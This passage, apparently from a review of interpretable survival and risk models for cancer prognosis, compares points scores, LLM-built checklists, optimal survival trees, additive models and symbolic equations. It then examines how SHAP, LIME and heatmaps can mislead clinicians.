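Here yᵢ is +1 if patient i had the event and −1 if not, and λ·xᵢ is the patient's total score, including a constant. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Each weight must be a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5.

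The first part of the formula is the average penalty for wrong predictions. A patient who died adds 0.11 to the sum if her predicted risk was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. The second part adds C₀ for each input. If C₀ is 0.01, an extra input lowers the total only if it reduces the average penalty by more than 0.01.

With 20 inputs and 11 possible weights for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ scores, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM uses the fact that the penalty curves upwards like a bowl, so a flat plane touching it at one point lies below it everywhere else. Many such planes together give a lower limit on the penalty. The program discards any region of weights where this limit is higher than the penalty of the best score found so far. When the limit equals that penalty, the program has proved that no better score exists. In a test with 50,000 simulated records and 20 inputs, it came within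 10% of the optimum after nine minutes and reached it in just under four hours.

If the score proven to be the best possible still predicts badly, the developers know that their restrictions are too tight and that a longer search won't help. They can also add restrictions of their own, such as a limit of three age thresholds.

FasterRisk runs faster but does not prove that its scores are optimal. It first builds a regression with few inputs, adding one at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each step. It then swaps inputs in and out to collect other regressions that fit nearly as well. Finally, it tries 20 multipliers on each regression and rounds the weights one by one, accounting for how each rounding affects the total penalty. This produces a collection of scores from which the user picks one.

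Liu and colleagues present two scores built from the same data on women who had a biopsy for a breast lesion. The scores are diagnostic because they estimate the chance that the lesion is malignant, but a prognostic score would look the same.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Well-defined margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiky margin | 2 | 2 |
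| Aged 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

On new patients, score A had an AUC of 0.853 and score B had 0.859, so they performed almost equally well. Both give a risk of 65% for a woman of 50 with an irregular lesion and neither type of margin. But for a woman of 62 with an oval, well-defined lesion, score A gives −4 points and a risk of 14%, while score B gives −1 point and a risk of 22%. Both scores are readable, but a doctor can't tell from reading them which risk to believe. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the score that best fits one's knowledge of the field. That seems reasonable, though two doctors could then choose different scores and give the same woman different risks.

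Both methods predict a yes-or-no outcome, which is awkward for prognosis. A developer has to choose a time point, such as five years after surgery, and decide how to handle patients whose follow-up ended before then.

### Checklists from a language model

A checklist is a points score in which every item counts for one point. RiskSLIM and FasterRisk select from inputs prepared in advance, but many useful clinical rules combine or compare measurements. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which uses a language model to generate such rules.

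The language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) receives a description of the dataset and summary statistics, but no patient records. It proposes yes-or-no rules in a fixed format, which allows thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short combinations using "and" or "or". A conventional program then tests each rule on patient data and rejects it if its AUC on its own is too low or if it flags nearly the same patients as a rule already accepted. A second language model removes rules that make no clinical sense. A third assembles a short checklist from the remaining rules and revises it using the program's performance results for each version. The program also sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

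One of the resulting checklists predicts death from cystic fibrosis, a lung disease. A patient gets a point for each of the following:

- lung function has fallen at least 15% from its best in five years
- lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value
- lung function is at or below 30% of the predicted value
- the patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

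Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% also meets the 50% rule and so is at high risk on lung function alone. The equal weights are therefore not quite what they seem, since very poor lung function counts double. A doctor can work this out in a few seconds from the printed list. (The doctor would also notice that the paper gives the period as one year in the text and three years in the table.)

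Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had a mean AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. This is a good result for a checklist whose items all count the same. On the cancer task, AgentScore's AUC was only 0.59 and logistic regression's was 0.64, so the checklist lost more than a third of the regression's small advantage over chance. An older method that picks checklist items from ready-made inputs reached 0.62, which suggests that the language model's rules were part of the problem.

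Testing the checklists matters more than proposing them. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had a language model write checklists without any checks or feedback, the mean AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Removing only the check for overlapping rules lowered it to 0.69.

### Trees for survival data

A survival tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort patients into groups, called leaves, each with its own survival curve. The traditional method builds the tree greedily, which means the computer finds the best first question and keeps it, then finds the best question for each of the two resulting groups, and so on.

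This can miss patterns that depend on two facts together. Suppose a protein is a bad sign in tumours with hormone receptors and a good sign in tumours without them:

| | Protein present | Protein absent |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors present | 60 of 100 die | 20 of 100 die |
| Receptors absent | 20 of 100 die | 60 of 100 die |

Asking first about either the protein or the receptors splits patients into two groups, and 40% die in each. A greedy program will therefore start with any other question that separates patients even slightly, although asking about both the protein and the receptors would separate them very well.

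An optimal method considers whole trees. The number of trees is huge, since with 50 possible questions there are about 780 billion ways to fill the seven places in a tree three questions deep. SurTree, from Huisman, van der Linden and Demirović (2024), in *Optimal Survival Trees*, copes with this by solving small problems once and storing the answers. Leaving aside a limit on the total number of questions, its rule is

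T(D, d) = the smallest value, over all questions f, of T(D answering no to f, d − 1) + T(D answering yes to f, d − 1)

T(D, d) is the lowest error any tree can achieve for a group of patients D with d levels of questions left. The rule works because the error in one leaf does not depend on the other leaves, so the program can find the best subtree for each side separately. The rule also saves work, because women with grade 3 tumours and affected nodes are the same group whichever question comes first.

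To measure the error, SurTree assumes that each leaf's hazard is a constant multiple θ of the hazard for all patients. The best estimate of θ is the number of deaths in the leaf divided by the number expected if its patients had died at the overall rate. If a leaf has 30 deaths where 20 were expected, θ is 1.5. If 70% of all patients survive five years, five-year survival in this leaf is estimated at 0.7 to the power 1.5, or 59%. Minimizing the error then means choosing the tree with the largest total of deaths × log(θ) over its leaves. A split into one leaf with 30 deaths and another with 10, where 20 were expected in each, scores 30 × log(1.5) + 10 × log(0.5), or 5.2. A split that leaves 20 deaths on each side scores zero.

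*Optimal Sparse Survival Trees* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2024) uses a different error measure, the integrated Brier score. At each moment, the error is the squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is alive and 0 if she has died. A prediction of 0.7 gives an error of 0.09 if she is alive and 0.49 if she has died. The method averages these errors over time, with weights to correct for censoring, and adds a fixed penalty for each leaf. This version does not assume proportional hazards.

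Their program also skips trees that can't be the best. Two patients with identical inputs will be in the same leaf of every tree, so if one died early and the other lived for years, no tree can predict both perfectly. The program adds up these unavoidable errors for a partly built tree, plus the charge for leaves. If the total is already higher than that of the best complete tree so far, it abandons that branch of the search. On the data from the German breast cancer trial that Royston and Altman used to test their Rotterdam model, the search took an average of 0.2 seconds.

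"Optimal" means less than it appears to. It refers to the patients used to build the tree, and SurTree considers only about ten cut-off points for each numerical input. On simulated training data, SurTree scored up to 34% better than a greedy method. The differences for new patients were much smaller. In three cancer datasets, the C-indexes were:

| | Greedy | Local search | SurTree |
|---|---|---|---|
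| Rotterdam breast cancer | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wilms tumour (a childhood kidney cancer) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Local search (middle column) starts with many random trees and improves each of them one question at a time. Across 15 datasets of all kinds, SurTree did significantly better than the greedy method but not significantly better than local search.

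### Why trees change when the data change

A small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree, as *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a text for physicists, notes. Optimal search does not remove this well-known weakness. If one death in the split above moved from the first leaf to the second, making the counts 29 and 11, the split's value would fall from 5.2 to 4.2. A rival question with a value of 4.7 would then replace it at the top of the tree. Every question below it would apply to different groups of patients, so those questions would probably change too.

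With large samples, the different trees predict about equally well, according to the same text. This is reassuring about the predictions, but less so for a doctor who has taken the top question to be the most important fact about the disease. The differences between trees also cause trouble when a hospital updates its model. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes a common situation in which a developer starts with a small dataset, retrains as more patients' records come in, and gets a noticeably different tree. Staff who had learned the old tree would then have to learn the new one.

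*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, introduced the local search method and tested how changes in the training data affected the trees. The better-optimised local search trees were generally slightly more stable than greedy ones, but random noise in the inputs affected both in similar ways.

### One curve for each input

In an additive model, each input makes its own contribution to the risk, and the contributions add up:

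log hazard = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(tumour size) + f₃(nodes) + …

An ordinary Cox model is the special case in which every f is a straight line. PREDICT is another special case, with curves for age, tumour size and nodes. Score B above is also additive. Its two age items together form a step function that gives no points below age 45, one point from 45 to 59 and four points from 60.

Statisticians traditionally choose the type of curve themselves, often a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. An explainable boosting machine learns the shape from the data. It starts with the same prediction for everyone. Then it takes one input, such as age, fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. It does the same for tumour size, then for nodes, and cycles through the inputs thousands of times. Because each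 tree uses only one input, the age trees add up to a single graph of age against risk. The trees can then be discarded, since the graphs contain everything needed to make a prediction.

The standard version predicts a number or a yes-or-no outcome, so it must be adapted for censored data. One way is to replace its measure of error with the one from the Cox model. Another is to divide follow-up into years and give each patient one row of data per year. A woman who died in her third year contributes three rows, with the outcomes "no", "no" and "yes". A woman who left the study alive after two years contributes two rows of "no". An ordinary yes-or-no model trained on these rows, with the year as an input, learns the risk of dying in each year among those still alive. This method uses everything known about the woman who left without assuming anything about what happened to her later.

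A clinician can inspect each curve and change it. For example, the curve for nodes might add 0.9 to the log hazard at nine nodes but only 0.7 at fifteen, because the very few women with that many happened to do well. An oncologist who thought this was due to chance could raise the second figure to 0.9, which would increase the predicted hazard at fifteen nodes by 22% and leave the predictions for other women unchanged. PREDICT's developers made a similar change to their tumour-size curve. But the computer fitted the other curves alongside the original one, so somebody has to check the model's calibration after such a change.

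A purely additive model cannot represent the protein and receptor example, where the effect of one input reverses depending on the other. To handle such cases, explainable boosting machines add terms for pairs of inputs, which a user can view as coloured maps. Rovito and Virgolin (2025), in *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression*, object that the number of maps soon becomes unmanageable. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairs, and the 31 inputs in one of their breast cancer datasets have 465. In practice a developer would keep only the few most useful pairs, but then the model's readability depends on that selection.

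### Searching for an equation

In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form of the equation, trying out combinations of inputs, constants and operations such as multiplication and logarithms. Rovito and Virgolin use a method modelled on evolution. They start with 1,000 random Cox models, each built from a few short expressions. In each of 100 generations, the program swaps pieces between models, alters others at random and keeps the models that best combine a high C-index with few inputs. This produces a set of equations ranging from simple ones to more accurate ones.

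They tested this on METABRIC, a collection of about 2,500 breast cancer cases. Equations with three inputs had a median C-index of 0.67 on new patients, compared with 0.62 for survival trees and between 0.63 and 0.66 for a Cox model, depending on how they scaled the data. One of the equations for the log hazard is:

0.177x₀ − 4.947 log(x₀²) + 1.407 log|x₀ + 0.046| + 2.303 log|x₃ + x₆| − 1.434 log|x₆ − 2.725| − 20.835

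The formula is close to unreadable, even though it has only three inputs and anyone with a calculator can work it out. The paper doesn't define x₀, x₃ and x₆, but names alone would not make the formula clear. x₀ appears in three terms with opposing effects, and it takes some calculus to see that together they make a U-shaped curve with its lowest point near x₀ = 48. That shape would be quite sensible if x₀ is age in years.

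The term with 2.725 is worse because the predicted hazard goes to infinity as x₆ approaches that value. If x₆ only takes whole numbers, as tumour grade does, no patient will ever be at 2.725, and the term just assigns −0.78, 0.46 and 1.85 to the values 1, 2 and 3. In effect, the evolutionary search has used a logarithm to build a three-row table, and the table itself would have been far clearer. Rovito and Virgolin do not try to interpret their equations, and say only that they "stand a chance of being interpretable".

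Allowing if-then rules inside equations does not necessarily make them easier to read. In *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025) tested whether their program, Brush, could rediscover an existing hospital score for cardiac arrest risk, a short table that assigns points for four measurements. The model they print starts with a sensible rule that flags patients who breathe 21 or more times a minute. But one later branch subtracts the heart rate from the patient's age, and another divides −189.94 by the oxygen level, which the original score does not use. The model's predictions were nearly right, but the original table is easier to follow.

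### A breast cancer formula from a neural network

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks can also produce an equation. In each layer, an ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a fixed function. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network instead learns a separate curve for every connection and only adds up the results. If the network is small, a person can look at each curve. A program can also remove connections that contribute little and replace the remaining curves with familiar functions such as square roots.

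SurvKAN, from Mastroleo, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *SurvKAN*, applies this to survival and treats time as one more input. On the German breast cancer trial, the simplified network became:

log hazard = −0.05 × age + 0.68 × time + 0.06 × tumour size + 0.38 × grade II + 0.30 × grade III − 0.30 × progesterone receptors + 0.37 × no hormone therapy + 0.65 × √(3.07 × positive nodes + 2.88) − 2.01

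This formula looks much easier to read than the METABRIC equation. Each input has a name and its own term, so the formula is an additive model. But a doctor could not use it, because the units are missing. Mastroleo and colleagues say that they scaled time to run from 0 to 1. They don't say how they scaled anything else, though they must have scaled at least some of it, because progesterone receptor levels in these data run into the hundreds, and with a weight of −0.30 per unit, a level of 100 would make recurrence all but impossible. The effect of age also depends on the units. If the weight of −0.05 is per year, a woman 20 years younger than another has 2.7 times the hazard, but if it is per standard deviation, or roughly ten years, she has only 1.1 times the hazard.

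The same problem affects the square root of the number of positive nodes. The table below shows the hazard relative to that of a woman with one positive node. The first column of results treats the input as a plain count. The second assumes that the authors subtracted the average, about 5 nodes in this trial, and divided by the standard deviation, about 5.5. The third comes from Royston and Altman's Rotterdam model.

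| Positive nodes | SurvKAN, plain count | SurvKAN, standardised | Rotterdam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 38 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 115 | 8.5 | 4.1 |

The plain count gives absurd results, so the standardised version is probably right. The authors could also have scaled the nodes from 0 to 1, as they did time, but then the woman with the most nodes would have only 1.6 times the hazard of the woman with the fewest.

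Mastroleo and colleagues read the square root as a saturation effect. They say the first few nodes drastically raise the risk of death, and further nodes matter less beyond about 20. The trial and the formula don't support parts of this reading. The trial's outcome was recurrence-free survival, so the formula is not about death alone. Every woman in the trial had at least one positive node, so the data can't show how risk changes between none and one. The square root also has no threshold, at 20 or anywhere else, because it flattens gradually from the start.

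Whether the formula shows saturation depends on the scale. It gives the logarithm of the hazard, which flattens as nodes increase because each extra node multiplies the hazard by a smaller factor than the one before. Converting back to the hazard itself largely cancels this flattening. In the standardised column, going from 20 nodes to 30 adds more to the hazard than going from 9 to 20. The hazard in the Rotterdam model does level off, since it can never exceed 5.7 times that of a woman with one node.

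Two of their other interpretations are also doubtful. They say that the formula correctly identifies tumour grade as raising the risk. Grades II and III do raise it compared with grade I, but grade II has a larger weight than grade III, which is the wrong way round. (If they coded grade so that a grade III tumour counts for both terms, the weights would add up to 0.68 and the order would be right, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.) They also describe the positive weight for time as consistent with an accelerating recurrence risk, but oncologists usually expect the recurrence rate to peak in the first few years after surgery and then decline, which a straight line in time cannot represent.

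The time term also keeps the hazards proportional in the printed formula, because time does not interact with any other input. The paper does not mention this, although its main argument for SurvKAN is that the method drops the assumption of proportional hazards. The full network may well have learned something more flexible that the simplified formula has lost.

Despite its problems, the formula closely agrees with the Rotterdam model on hormone therapy. Its weight for not having the therapy is 0.37, and the Rotterdam weight for having it is −0.35. The formula also includes its own baseline, which printed Cox models usually lack, so a doctor could calculate a patient's chance of recurrence if the units were right. SurvKAN had the highest C-index of eight methods on this trial, 0.681 compared with 0.641 for a linear Cox model, though the margins of error overlap widely. Those figures are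 for the trained network, and Mastroleo and colleagues give none for the simplified formula.

The need to print units is even clearer in their second formula, for METABRIC, which contains the term 1.29 × sin(0.61 × age − 0.78). If age is in years, this term would make a woman's predicted risk rise and fall about every ten years throughout her life.

### What a person can do unaided

Someone with no computer might want to remember a model, work out a patient's risk, check whether the model makes sense or change it.

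| | Recall | Compute | Check | Amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score or checklist | Yes, if it is short | In the head, with a table for the risk | Each item's points | Easy to change an item, but the risk table then needs redoing |
| Survival tree | Only a small one | Answer the questions and read off the curve | Each group's survival | Easy to replace a group's curve, hard to change a question |
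| Additive model | No | Read each graph and add up | Each curve | Redraw one curve, then check calibration |
| Equation | Rarely | With a calculator, if the units are known | Only if each input has its own simple term | Easy to change the constant, often hard to change anything else |

Checklists are clearly easier to remember and faster to use than point scores. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that even adding +5 and −3 is a burden for a busy doctor, and most of the 18 clinicians they asked preferred AgentScore's checklists to FasterRisk's scores. But few decisions about cancer treatment have to be made from memory at the bedside. An oncologist discussing chemotherapy usually has a computer and some time, so being able to check and correct the model should matter more than being able to remember it.

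On that basis, additive models are the most useful. A doctor can question the effect of tumour size without considering age, and a statistician can correct one curve without changing the others. In a tree, changing the first question changes the meaning of every group below it. In the METABRIC equation, correcting the effect of x₀ would require adjusting three terms at once.

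## How do post-hoc methods explain a black box, and when do they mislead?

A black box has no weights, curves or questions that a doctor can check, but anyone who can run it can enter patient data and see what it predicts. Many post-hoc explanation methods change a patient's inputs, record how the prediction changes, and summarize the results in a few numbers or a picture. Ladbury, Zarinshenas and colleagues, in *Utilization of model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence frameworks in oncology*, identify SHAP and LIME as the main methods that work with any kind of model.

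### Sharing out a prediction

SHAP divides the gap between one patient's prediction and a baseline among the model's inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model predicts the five-year risk of recurrence from three yes-or-no facts, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

risk (%) = 10 + 8 × affected nodes + 4 × grade 3 + 6 × over 70 + 12 × affected nodes × grade 3

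The last term is an interaction because it adds 12 points only when a woman has both affected nodes and a grade 3 tumour. The formula is short enough to understand without SHAP, so a reader can check SHAP's explanation against it.

A woman of 75 with affected nodes and a grade 3 tumour has a risk of 40%. Take as the baseline a woman with none of the three, whose risk is 10%. SHAP has to divide the 30 points between nodes, grade and age. It starts from the baseline woman and gives her the patient's characteristics one at a time. If nodes come first, they add 8 points. If they come after grade, they add 20, because they complete the interaction. There is no natural order, so SHAP averages over all six:

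| Order | Nodes | Grade | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, grade, age | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Nodes, age, grade | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Grade, nodes, age | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Grade, age, nodes | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Age, nodes, grade | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Age, grade, nodes | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| **Average** | **14** | **10** | **6** |

The general formula for the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |M|! (p − |M| − 1)! / p! ] × ( v(M and j) − v(M) )

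Here p is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set M of inputs other than j. v(M) is the prediction when the inputs in M have the patient's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in M come before j. For nodes, the formula gives 8/3 + 20/6 + 8/6 + 20/3, which is 14 again.

SHAP's shares always add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and an input that never changes the prediction gets zero. But SHAP splits an interaction's effect by convention. Here it gives 6 of the interaction's 12 points to nodes and 6 to grade, and a doctor who sees the result can't tell that those points depend on the combination.

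The baseline is usually an average over many patients. If half of all women have each characteristic, independently of the others, the average risk is 22%. The same patient is then only 18 points above the baseline, with 8.5 points attributed to nodes, 6.5 to grade and 3 to age.

Three inputs need only eight predictions, but 20 inputs need more than a million. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes the values efficiently. For other models, the software usually samples the combinations, which adds some random error.

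### A simple model around one patient

LIME describes a black box only in the neighbourhood of one patient. The software invents many patients who resemble her and gets the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those predictions, giving the closest neighbours the most weight. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, write the task as finding the simple model g that minimises

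L(f, g, w) + Φ(g)

L measures how far g is from the black box f on the invented patients, w weights those patients by closeness, and Φ penalizes complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They describe the black box's predictions, and the calculation uses no real patient outcomes.

LIME's explanation can change with the width of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. Suppose a black box predicts a 10% risk for every tumour below 3 cm and 30% for every tumour of 3 cm or more, and the patient's tumour measures 2.8 cm. If LIME samples tumours within 1 mm of hers, size appears to have no effect. If it samples evenly within 1 cm, the best-fitting line rises by 14 percentage points per centimetre. Within 2 cm, it rises by 7. A doctor couldn't tell from any of these lines that the risk jumps at 3 cm.

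### When the prediction is a curve

A survival model may predict a whole curve instead of one number, so both methods need adapting. Kovalev and colleagues adapted LIME by using a Cox model as the simple model. Their program, SurvLIME, gets the black box's cumulative hazard (the running total of the hazard up to each moment) for every invented neighbour, then looks for the Cox model whose cumulative hazards are closest on average. The coefficients have their usual meaning, but only for patients similar to the one whose prediction is being explained.

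However, a Cox coefficient stays the same over time. If the black box has learned that a lack of hormone receptors is dangerous in the first few years but matters little afterwards, SurvLIME has to represent both effects with one number. *SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by applying the Shapley formula to the predicted chance of survival at each time point, so each input gets its own curve. At each time point, the curves add up to the difference between the patient's predicted chance of survival and the average prediction.

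Suppose a woman's predicted survival is 85% at two years and 70% at ten, compared with averages of 93% and 76%. The lack of receptors might account for 7 of the 8 percentage points between her prediction and the average at two years, but only 1 of the 6 at ten. To rank the inputs, Krzyziński and colleagues add up the absolute height of each input's curve over time, so early harm and later benefit don't cancel out. In their experiments, this ranking identified the important inputs better than SurvLIME did.

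These curves are easy to misread, because an input's share of survival can change over time even when its effect on the hazard is constant. Take a Cox model with two unfavourable facts, each of which doubles the hazard:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with neither fact | 90% | 50% |
| With one | 81% | 25% |
| With both | 66% | 6% |
| Loss from each alone, added together | 18 points | 50 points |
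| Actual loss from both | 24 points | 44 points |

SHAP would give each fact 12 points early and 22 points late, compared with a patient who has neither. The facts also seem to reinforce each other early and overlap later, although the Cox model has no interaction term. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that even an ordinary Cox model produces interactions when its output is a survival probability. These interactions appear because the survival formula raises one number to the power of another.

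Langbein and colleagues also extended SurvSHAP(t) to pairs of inputs, in a method called SurvSHAP-IQ. For the 75-year-old woman above, this kind of explanation would give 8 points to nodes, 4 to grade, 6 to age and 12 to the combination of nodes and grade, which are the model's actual coefficients. Exact calculation is feasible only for about ten inputs or fewer, so models with more inputs need approximations.

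Langbein and colleagues tried the method on a model of survival in uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. The model combines 100 decision trees, uses nine numerical inputs, and had a C-index of 0.758 on 77 validation patients. Age, the tumour's largest diameter and the rate of cell division had the most influence on its predictions. A small diameter and a low division rate each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative, so having both raised it by less than the sum of the two effects. They suggest that the two inputs are partly redundant in the model.

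That may be right, but a negative interaction can appear without any redundancy. If baseline survival is 50% and two favourable facts each halve the hazard, either one alone raises survival by 21 points, while both together raise it by 34 rather than 41. Repeating the analysis on the logarithm of the hazard would help show whether the interaction comes from redundancy or from the survival scale. Langbein and colleagues say that only the log-hazard scale shows the underlying interactions without such artefacts.

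### Heatmaps for images

When the input is a scan, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Integrated gradients goes from a blank image to the real one in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. Grad-CAM highlights the regions where one of the network's layers responds in a way that affects the output. These methods show which regions influenced the prediction, but not how the network used them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked much the same as the one for "transverse flute". Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that heatmaps did worse than clinicians in a test on medical images.

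### The baseline changes the answer

Suppose a hospital treats only women with affected nodes, and it chooses as its baseline a patient with no other risk factor. The three-input model predicts a risk of 18% for her and 40% for the 75-year-old woman. SHAP attributes 16 points of the difference to grade, 6 to age and none to nodes, because both patients have affected nodes. The model would predict only 20% for the 75-year-old if her nodes were clear, but a doctor might conclude from the SHAP values that nodes don't matter to this prediction.

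*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this kind of inference from published medical research. Researchers studying which eligibility rules affect clinical trial results took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio.

Using the average prediction as a baseline can mislead in survival models, because a few long survivors can pull it far from the typical patient. For example, if five patients have predicted survival times of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 24 years, the mean is 6 years and the median is 2. For a patient with a prediction of 4 years, an explanation that starts from the mean has to show why her predicted survival is two years shorter than the baseline, while one that starts from the median has to show why it is two years longer. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) therefore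 recommends the median, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that this works only for models that predict a survival time, which are rare in practice.

### Credit spreads over correlated inputs

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for women with affected nodes and 10% for everyone else, and ignores tumour size completely. Half of all women have large tumours. Nodes are affected in 80% of those women and in 20% of women with small tumours, so the average prediction is 25%. There are two ways to calculate SHAP values for a woman with a large tumour and affected nodes:

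| How the software fills in unknown inputs | Nodes | Tumour size |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all patients | +15 | 0 |
| From patients who match on the known inputs | +10.5 | +4.5 |

With random filling, tumour size gets no credit because changing it never changes the prediction. Matching takes into account that large tumours usually come with affected nodes, so learning that the tumour is large raises the expected prediction from 25% to 34%. Size then gets part of the credit, although the model never uses it. Langbein and colleagues proved that this can also happen in survival models.

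Random filling is more faithful in this example, but it can create impossible patients, such as a woman with no affected nodes whose stage implies that she has several. The black box was not trained on such patients, so its predictions for them may be nonsense, but they still count towards the SHAP values. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that someone can exploit SHAP's weaknesses to produce false explanations. The recommended defence is to leave unrealistic patients out of the calculation.

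### Methods disagree about the same patient

SHAP gave the 75-year-old woman's nodes 14 points, her grade 10 and her age 6. A version of LIME that relied almost entirely on neighbours who differ from her in one fact would give 20, 16 and 6. Both sets are correct. SHAP's numbers divide up the 30-point difference between her risk and the baseline woman's. LIME's measure how far her risk would fall if one fact were different, and they add up to 42 rather than 30 because they count the interaction twice. A doctor can't tell from a bar chart labelled "contribution to risk" which of these it shows.

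SHAP and LIME often agree in practice. Ladbury and colleagues describe a study of ten-year breast cancer survival that compared the two methods for every patient. The explanations agreed in 95.4% of cases overall, and in at least 87.8% for each input.

*Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a master's thesis by Tomasson and Westerkull (2026), used clinical records and one PET scan slice per patient for about 4,100 people with lymphoma. PET scans show where tissue is taking up sugar. On the clinical records, a Cox model and a small neural network performed almost equally well, with C-indexes of 0.762 and 0.768. SHAP and integrated gradients gave similar explanations of the network. Both ranked lymphoma type and an input called "days to diagnosis" as most important. That input is the patient's age in days, but a doctor could easily mistake it for a delay in diagnosis.

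The explanation methods gave conflicting results for the scans, although the imaging network had a C-index of about 0.74. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the bright areas of high sugar uptake, while occlusion highlighted broad areas, much of them dim. Grad-CAM's results also differed between layers of the network, with the same part of the body raising the predicted risk in one layer and lowering it in another.

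Tomasson and Westerkull take the overlap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients as a sign that the network relies on the bright areas, but some of that overlap may come from how integrated gradients is calculated. The method multiplies each pixel's effect by its difference from the blank image, so black pixels always get zero credit and bright ones tend to get more. The thesis also shows heatmaps for only a few patients, so we can't tell how often the two methods conflict. When they do, it is hard to see how a doctor could settle the conflict for a particular patient.

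### Retraining changes the ranking

If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can use either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted tree models to tell malignant from benign breast samples, a diagnostic task rather than a prognostic one. Two of the 30 inputs, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98. SHAP ranked these two inputs in opposite orders in 48% of the model pairs they compared, about as often as would happen by chance.

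Each model was also tested on different patients, which exaggerates the instability. Holding the test patients fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs of inputs from 162 to 102 out of 435. Correlation alone doesn't cause instability. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped places only 2% of the time, because one input was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking method can avoid the problem. If one model relies more on perimeter and an equally good one relies more on area, a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them, so it can't be stable. A stable ranking, which is the same for both models, can avoid contradicting either one only by tying the two features, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

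The paper recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, and claims this brings the rate of reversals below 1%. That held for the simulated data, but in the breast data the two inputs still swapped places 30% of the time with 25 models. The rate was zero with 50 models, but the study had only 50, so there was probably just one average and nothing to compare it with. The paper's more useful suggestion is that developers report the combined share of a group of correlated inputs and tell readers that the split within the group is arbitrary.

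Readable models also have this problem when two inputs are near-duplicates. With either kind of model, it is a mistake to read a ranking of inputs as a ranking of what matters in the disease.

### What attributions cannot tell a doctor

Here is a second model, without an interaction:

risk (%) = 10 + 14 × affected nodes + 10 × grade 3 + 6 × over 70

The second model also predicts 40% for the 75-year-old woman and 10% for the baseline woman, and SHAP again gives 14, 10 and 6. But if a pathologist re-examines the slide and changes the grade from 3 to 2, the first model's prediction falls to 24% and the second's to 30%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the SHAP explanations, because they were identical.

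Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose shares add up to the gap from the baseline and which treats the inputs of an additive model separately. If the black box could be any function from a rich enough family, such as the neural networks people use in practice, these methods can do no better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. A positive share doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the prediction. In PREDICT's formula for ER-positive disease, for example, a woman of 30 gets a positive share for her age compared with a woman of 43, but being a little older would lower her risk.

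The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions do work for linear models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. An oncologist who wonders what the grade contributes can change it, run the model again and read off the result, 24%, within seconds and without a theory of how to divide credit among the inputs.

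### Credit is not cause

A patient who asks why her risk is high often wants to know what she could do about it. She can't learn that from an attribution, because it describes the model's calculation rather than her disease. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, accept that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model does.

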